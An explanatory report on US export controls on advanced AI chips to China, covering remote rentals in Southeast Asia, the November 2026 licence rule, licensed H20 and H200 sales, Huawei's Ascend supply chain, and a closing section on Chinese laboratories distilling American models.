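The day before the House hearing, Nvidia said it would start requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips. It had previously offered location checks as an option and opposed a bill to make them compulsory (Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*). The software would help with installed chips, but it could not have confirmed the warehouse explanation, because a chip in a box sends no signal. If a chip sent no signal for months, that would at least be a reason to visit.

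At a public Senate hearing on 3 December, senators complained about remote access as well as smuggling. Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He said "that door must be slammed shut" if advanced chips are going to China (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The government had begun to restrict remote access two weeks earlier.

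### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

The documents Reuters reviewed list 110 contract entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. That total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so it does not measure Megaspeed's revenue. Apex appears repeatedly as a customer for computing services. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, under an agreement that runs until March 2028.

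Both deposits came to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's order from Aivres a few months later cost about $3.2 million per rack. If the systems were similar racks, Apex's deposits were large enough to cover the full price of the hardware.

Some of the quantities also match. One Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips. Another Apex agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). Speedmatrix ordered 249 Blackwell racks from Aivres. Each rack provides about 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, and 249 times 180 is exactly 44,820. Megaspeed seems to have been buying hardware to order for Alibaba's subsidiary.

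This weakens the charge that the machines went to someone else in Shanghai, because a customer that had paid for 249 racks in Southeast Asia would presumably have noticed. But it hurts Megaspeed on another charge, because a Chinese company that finances the machines and rents all of their output is close to being the buyer, and a Chinese buyer needed a licence. However, the match is only between orders on paper. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, and the records do not identify who ultimately used the computing power, as Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* points out.

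The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The *Wall Street Journal* has described Apex as the company that obtains computing capacity in the region for Alibaba. The share of this capacity used to train models, rather than to run finished ones for users, is not public.

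Renting also makes it harder to count computing power by country. Nvidia has attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, and Wong says most chips billed to Singapore never enter the country (Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). Sales records would therefore put many chips in the wrong country. Even a perfect inventory of Malaysian data centres would not show whether a Chinese company was using the chips.

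### Why renting was lawful

BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law, and doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule.

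The October 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers covers chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the preamble to its new rule, BIS now asserts that this always included chips whose main remote user was such a company, meaning one that used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS also asks companies that broke the requirement to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

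If BIS's new reading holds, some of the largest rentals were unlawful all along. Apex's deals may be among them, depending on its share of each site and its part in buying the hardware. But a court might well be reluctant to punish companies that had relied on the earlier advice. Smaller rentals, in which Chinese customers used less than half of a data centre, were lawful even under the new reading.

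### The rule of 19 November 2026

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit also covers those companies' subsidiaries. The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre does not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the restricted use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

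An H100 scores about 15,830 units, so 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight, reach the limit. Only 334 B200s are needed to reach it (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice the limit each year without a licence.

In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million units are 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40 percent utilisation over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), that gives:

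7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

This is enough to train a model with 40 billion active parameters on a little under 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so a Chinese company could still complete a training run of that size in about four months on rented chips below the limit. But a run of 10^26 operations, on the scale of the newest models, would take more than ten years at this rate. The 249 racks that Speedmatrix ordered would be about eighty times the limit.

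A company can't avoid the rule by splitting its training among several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked physically or digitally and work as one. Sites that aren't linked in this way could still run finished models for users. Enforcement will be difficult if a customer rents from several unrelated operators and links their machines itself, because each operator sees only its own part. The rule also covers a customer from a permitted country that trains models for a Chinese customer, but the data centre's operator has to discover the arrangement first.

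Under the new control, suppliers may still rent out computing power solely for recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts a user sees, if they report the arrangement to BIS. As written, the rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent computing power in Texas without the licence it would now need for the same rental in Malaysia.

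A separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, now requires a licence for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Exports are exempt only if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This closes the gap that let Megaspeed import chips freely. Malaysia's trade minister said operators should comply, but that his government had received no evidence of tenants of Malaysian data centres re-exporting chips in breach of US rules.

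The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which BIS never enforced. US export controls therefore restrict the chips a Chinese company uses to train a model abroad, but do not specifically control the finished model it takes home.

Data centres that already rent out more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The deadline applies even to chips that left the United States years ago, because BIS treats a change to a forbidden use as a new transfer (National Law Review (2026)). BIS will decide applications case by case, so large-scale renting to Chinese companies could end or continue under licence.

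## Licensed sales: the H20 and H200 chips

Chinese companies have also bought American AI chips legally. Until April 2025 they bought chips weak enough to need no licence, such as the H20. Since January 2026 they have also been able to buy the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. US officials approved the sale of 879,868 chips of that class in about six months, more than ten times as many as the front buyer in the Super Micro case could have bought. But by late October 2026 Nvidia had probably sold at most 120,000, largely because China's government held back imports.

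### The H20

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to meet the October 2023 limits. An H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, depending on the number format, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The limits did not cover memory, so Nvidia could keep the chip's memory fast.

Fast memory helps in running models because a chip has to read every active parameter from memory to produce each token. A model with 50 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 50 gigabytes. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 80 times a second and produce about 80 tokens a second for a single user. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, which allows 67 tokens a second.

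The H20's slow arithmetic matters when it serves many users at once, because it then computes a token for every user each time it reads the model from memory. A token takes about 100 billion operations (two per parameter), so the H20 can produce at most roughly 3,000 tokens a second, a limit it reaches with about 37 users. An H100 could in principle produce almost 20,000. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so it depends most on arithmetic speed, and the H20 is a poor choice for it.

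Companies could still train models on the H20 if they had enough of the chips. When the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, it told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports. The administration reversed itself in July. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected, citing reports that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, probably with enough of them to count as a supercomputer under US rules. He wanted a limit set just above the best chip China could make in quantity, and adjusted as China's industry changed, rather than a return to the ban.

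Beijing then told companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns. Nvidia had already promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips, and it halted production (*Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*, from The Decoder). H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. An eight-chip H20 board had sold for about $172,000, so that was about 2,300 chips.

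### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that its competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. It also has more and faster memory than the H100, which makes it good for both training and running models.

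The government collects its share as an import duty. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the chips travel from factories in Taiwan to the United States for inspection, incur the 25 percent duty there and then go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January. Until then, BIS refused licences for such chips by default. It now decides case by case if a chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 on processing performance, and AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the limit. The B200 scores about 36,000, so it does not qualify for case-by-case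 review.

To qualify, an exporter has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them;
- exports of the product to China, measured in processing performance, will not exceed half of what American customers have received since its launch;
- the chips are not for military use, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves.

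These conditions limit how many chips are sold better than they limit how the chips are used. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no faster than the exporter says. After delivery, BIS relies mostly on the buyer to screen its own customers, and the Super Micro case showed that paperwork does little to stop a determined buyer.

Under one licence condition, if a buyer rents out the chips, neither the buyer nor its customers may share model weights trained on those chips with anyone the licence does not list, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a laboratory from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on rented H200s.

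The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

### The licence records

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish a summary of them. The summary covers December 2025 to May 2026. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China in that period and that BIS approved 879,868.

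BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips that exporters wanted to sell, but it had formally refused very few applications. Of 54 applications, it had approved 21, returned nine without a decision and denied one, and it was still reviewing 23, according to a Russian account of the records, *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). Five of the returned applications covered more than 1.1 million chips, nearly a third of the total requested, for ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

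| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | No |
| Tencent | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Li Auto | 8,260 | No |
| Great Wall Motor | 4,800 | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | Since June 2026 |

These seven account for about half of the approved chips. BIS had also cleared distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn, and customers can buy through them or directly from Nvidia. If some licences cover the same intended purchase both ways, the total overstates how many chips could have been shipped.

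Accounts conflict on how much of Tencent's request was approved. Eastland and Ford write in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that BIS approved all of it, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips requested. But J News Network reports that Nvidia had applied in December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 chips. A later, smaller application may have replaced that one.

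Outlook India (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips went to companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. He doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. His figure is correct if it covers Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 272,000 chips. But only Tencent, with 17 percent of the total, was formally on the Pentagon's list of such companies when BIS approved the licences, apart from a brief listing of the other three in February that the Pentagon withdrew. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying American chips.

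The committee also pointed out that public reports had linked some of the intermediaries in Nvidia's applications to a risk of diversion. One was Aivres, the server maker in the Megaspeed case.

If all the approved chips were H200s, they would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, a third more than xAI had at the end of 2025. Measured by approvals, this is by far the largest documented flow of American computing power to China.

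### From approval to delivery

In May 2026 BIS still listed the approved licences in its records as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few.

Nvidia's accounts imply a rough upper limit of 120,000 H200s sold to China over the two quarters to October. In the quarter to July, H200s for China made up less than 1 percent of the company's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia (2026). In the quarter to October, revenue from China was $2.4 billion. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, citing Reuters, gives a planned price of about $27,000 per chip, which works out to about 33,000 chips for the quarter to July and 89,000 for the quarter to October. The true number may well be lower, because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation products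 and not just H200s, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out. The estimate excludes AMD's sales.

Many of the chips that left the United States never entered mainland China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but it has a customs border with the mainland. At $27,000 each, the stored chips would be worth $16 billion, about five times the most Nvidia could have earned from H200s in China in those two quarters, so most of them were probably still unsold.

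Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. If there were five such companies, about 50,000 chips had entered mainland China with Beijing's approval, or about 6 percent of the number Washington had approved. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped all shipments of licensed Hopper chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned that month, gave no reason. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

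### Beijing's curbs

China's government restricted purchases in several steps. It summoned Nvidia over the H20's security, banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres and later required approval for each purchase of H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (Reuters, 2025) reports that after Trump's announcement in December 2025, officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200.

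Beijing relented a little in July 2026. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought it wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should run their models on Chinese chips. They also wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. Companies could use them in Hong Kong, but Goel notes in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that there is little spare power or data-centre space there.

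The shortage has raised prices. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia had planned to charge about $214,000 for the eight-chip board, the expensive part of such a server. Beijing's limits on lawful imports have thus made smuggling more profitable.

Chinese companies have also ordered less powerful chips that comply with the export rules. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If the card scores below 4,800, as earlier graphics cards for China did, each is worth at most 0.3 H100-equivalents and the whole order at most about 900,000. That could match the computing power of all the H200s and MI325Xs that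 BIS approved, though graphics cards usually have slower memory and links, which makes them poorly suited to large training runs. The cards may also not all be delivered, as happened with the H20.

### Whether to sell

Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A Chinese company that buys from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei, which then has less money to develop better chips. The buyer's programmers also keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to switch to another company's chips. The United States still withholds Blackwell and later chips from China. Nvidia says that blocking all exports only helped its foreign competitors.

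This argument was right about the companies, which wanted far more chips than BIS approved, and most of which still trained their models on Nvidia hardware. But the plan also depended on Beijing letting them buy. By January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already saying that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing later let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and tried to reserve running models for Chinese chips. The sales therefore helped Chinese AI developers without taking much business from Chinese chipmakers, which was close to the opposite of what Washington intended. Supporters of the plan can reply that the controls had already pushed China towards self-reliance and that the offer came too late. They may be right, but China was trying to replace foreign chips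 well before 2022.

Opponents of the sales worry most about how much total computing power China would gain. In a December 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, Moolenaar (2025) warned that the sales could give China millions of chips generations ahead of its own. He also disputed one reported reason for the decision, Huawei's progress, saying that this progress relied on chips the company had obtained illegally from abroad (Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill restricting such exports, Roll Call (2026) reported.

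The licences justify much of this worry. The 150,000 H200s approved for Tencent could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days at 40 percent utilisation. Tencent had reportedly received only 10,000 of them by August, and the same run would take more than nine months on those. China's import limits account for most of the shortfall.

Beijing may find those limits harder to keep now that Washington has restricted renting chips abroad. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has already cancelled a $150 million contract to lease B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The largest known supply within easy reach is the stockpile in Hong Kong, but Chinese companies probably can't use most of it unless Nvidia resumes sales.

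## Huawei's AI chips: parts made abroad and production at home

Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips partly to keep a market for Chinese ones, especially Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company in Shenzhen, designs these chips, but other companies make the parts. The most important parts in its best chip of 2025 came from Taiwanese and South Korean companies. In 2026, chips with foreign memory still supply roughly two-fifths of the computing power Huawei produces.

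### What an Ascend chip contains

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. Next to it are stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both rest on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon, whose thousands of fine wires carry data between them much faster than a circuit board could.

Huawei has its logic dies made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. The most advanced foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which also makes Nvidia's chips, and the best in China is SMIC. They differ mainly in lithography, the step that projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and raises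 the risk of defects. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM production. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM. China is strongest in packaging, because its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades and can still import much of the equipment.

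The US rules on foreign factories that use American technology also cover these parts, and Huawei has been on the US trade blacklist since 2019. SMIC's factories contain American machines too. Applied Materials lawfully sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of equipment between 2016 and September 2020, and in 2026 it agreed to pay a $252 million fine for later shipments to SMIC through South Korea (Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*).

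### The dies from TSMC

TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei in September 2020. In autumn 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million matching dies, most of which probably went to Huawei.

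Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers, or about $170 per die. The dies could have covered Huawei's output for more than a year. By Epoch AI's count, from late 2024 to the end of 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, which have one logic die each, and 610,000 of the later 910C, which has two. If a fifth of the packages failed, making them would have taken about 1.9 million dies.

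Members of Congress call Sophgo a front for Huawei. Sophgo denies any connection and says it gave TSMC evidence that it is unrelated to the Huawei investigation, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. BIS blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. How the dies Sophgo ordered reached Huawei is not public.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more (Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025)). That amount fits the legal maximum of twice the transaction's value, but no fine is publicly known. TSMC reported no fines for material regulatory violations in 2025, and the Applied Materials fine in February 2026 was still the second largest that BIS had ever imposed in a case of its own. TSMC said in 2025 that it had always complied with the rules and was cooperating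 with the investigation.

Foundries could once rely on what customers told them about a chip's performance. A January 2025 BIS rule required them to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they carry out certain checks. After the AI Diffusion Rule was withdrawn that May, it was unclear whether this requirement still applied. In August 2026, Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that it did (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

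The November 2026 rule is much stricter. A foundry must now presume that a logic chip is controlled if it has enough transistors and is made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer. (The numbers are names for manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors.) Chinese-owned designers can't rebut the presumption unless BIS has approved them (The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026)). The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old and also make chips for phones and cars. UDN cites a Reuters report that TSMC told Chinese customers to pause orders covered by the rule until they had US licences. TSMC has said only that it will follow the rules.

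### The memory stockpile

The US Bureau of Industry and Security banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the months before the ban took effect. Most of these companies could still buy HBM legally, but passing it on to Huawei, which was blacklisted, may have broken US rules.

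TechInsights found some of this older Samsung and SK Hynix memory, along with more TSMC dies, when it took apart several 910Cs in 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. Production used about 7.6 million of these by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for about 280,000 910Cs, at eight stacks per chip and after packaging losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up in 2026, so the stockpile reduced the ban's effect for about two years.

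Smuggling adds to the supply, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI bases its estimate on unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative.

### Production in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and sorts them by the memory they use:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM |
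| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's chips total 880,000 H100-equivalents, about the same computing power as the H200-class chips that BIS approved for China in six months. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

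Even this estimate may be too high. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's newest HBM works, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Huawei doesn't name the supplier of its own HBM. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

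Logic dies are a smaller constraint, partly because Huawei has made them smaller. Defects are scattered across every wafer, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If the defects are spread evenly, the share of dies that work is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and 35 percent of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Real yields are not public, and they may be higher because a designer can sell a die with its faulty part switched off.

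A wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller dies, about 50 of which would work. Huawei needs around 3 million dies to make 1.5 million chips, which would take about 5,000 wafers a month for a year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. But phone chips and other Chinese AI chips also need that capacity, and in late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing was rationing it in Huawei's favour.

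The smaller dies also do less arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 950 has about 0.5 times the computing power of an H100, compared with about 0.8 times for the older 910C. With less access to TSMC, Huawei has replaced its best chip with a slower one that is easier to make.

### Training models on Ascend chips

The 950DT, the version with HBM, performs about 10^15 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Its memory is slightly faster than the H100's. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei designed the more numerous 950PR mainly for processing users' prompts, which needs less memory speed than other parts of running a model.

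On paper, Huawei will soon have enough chips for a very large training run. At 30 percent utilisation over 90 days, a run of 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic would need:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 43,000 chips

That is about an eighth of the 950DTs in the 2026 estimate, though Huawei didn't plan to release this version until the last quarter of the year. Getting tens of thousands of chips to work together at that utilisation is the harder problem.

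Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and White House officials reportedly concluded in 2025 that it performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. Moolenaar objected that it needs more than five times as many chips to do so. A new system links 8,192 chips, but distant chips share connections, so its speed depends heavily on how well the software assigns related work to nearby chips.

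Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Others have succeeded in training models on Ascend chips. In 2025 Huawei used 8,192 of them to train Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, several times as many as training DeepSeek-V3. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that its developers trained and ran entirely on Ascend chips. They could redirect most commands written for CUDA automatically, but had to rebuild some core routines because the Nvidia versions did not work on Ascend.

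Large-scale training on Ascend chips is therefore possible, at least for Huawei's own engineers. But a model trained only on Chinese chips may still have depended on TSMC and Samsung, which made parts for many Ascend chips.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Huawei's output has grown quickly under the controls, from a reported 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024 to about 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and argues that the restrictions have sped up the effort to build a domestic supply chain (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he gave no figures (Kiến Thức, *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*).

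These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Much of the growth in 2025 came from TSMC dies and Korean memory, so it shows gaps in the export controls more than progress in Chinese production. Market share also rises when Nvidia sells less, and the US and Chinese governments have both been keeping Nvidia's chips out of China. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) notes that China's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls.

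Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. Restricting Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while restricting memory and chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can make. Xu says demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can supply. Additional customers therefore do not increase Huawei's output for now, and the limits on supply matter more.

The White House reportedly approved the H200 partly because it forecast in 2025 that production of the 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026. Moolenaar replied that China might not be able to make the chip at scale without TSMC. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 430,000 910Cs, all with foreign memory. By this rough comparison, Moolenaar has been closer to the truth so far.

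Moolenaar proposed selling China chips slightly better than those it makes itself, and aimed to hold its total computing power to 10 percent of America's (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025)). Critics answered that China desperately wanted to avoid depending on US chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that they were right.

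The case that controls help Huawei is stronger over the long term. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in CANN, which Huawei can fix and learn from when designing its next chips. The lack of advanced lithography has also pushed Huawei to stack one logic die on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It already mass-produces a phone chip this way, with 53.5 percent more transistors in the same area, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. US controls do not cover most of the equipment for bonding two layers, but Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030.

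China could become largely self-sufficient and still have far less computing power than the United States. With only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese memory makers expand their HBM capacity eighteenfold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million. That is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

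## Copying American models through their answers

A Chinese laboratory that lacks chips can save some computing power by training its model on the answers of a stronger American one, a method called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and three US agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a vast scale through false accounts, and China's government calls the accusation baseless. The accusers hold nearly all of the evidence. Chinese companies very likely have trained on American models' answers, but how much they gained is uncertain, and probably less than the US government believes.

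### How a student learns from a teacher

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. They send the teacher a large set of prompts, save its answers and train the student to predict those answers token by token. The student has usually gone through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Training on the teacher's answers then teaches it how to use what it learned from that text.

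"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In the original method, published in 2015, the student model learned to match the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible output. Customers who use a model over the internet don't get the information needed for that. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, therefore prefers the term "synthetic data", meaning text written by a model. Training on such data is routine, and American laboratories train smaller, cheaper models on text from their own large ones.

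A model trained on another model's reasoning traces, the working written out before each answer, learns much more about how to solve new problems than one trained only on final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, either on questions with final answers or on traces from commercial models, and tested it on school maths problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

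| What the student trained on | School maths solved | Competition maths solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Google's Gemini | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Anthropic's Claude | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from OpenAI's GPT | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The gain in school maths is very large, but the untrained model scored so close to zero that it probably failed partly because it didn't write out its working. If so, some of the gain came from learning that habit, which a student model can pick up from many teacher models. On the competition problems, the traces added only about five points at best.

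Records of tool use are valuable for a similar reason. When a model works as an agent, it opens files, runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else. Web pages rarely record whole sequences like this, so a student model has few other sources to learn them from.

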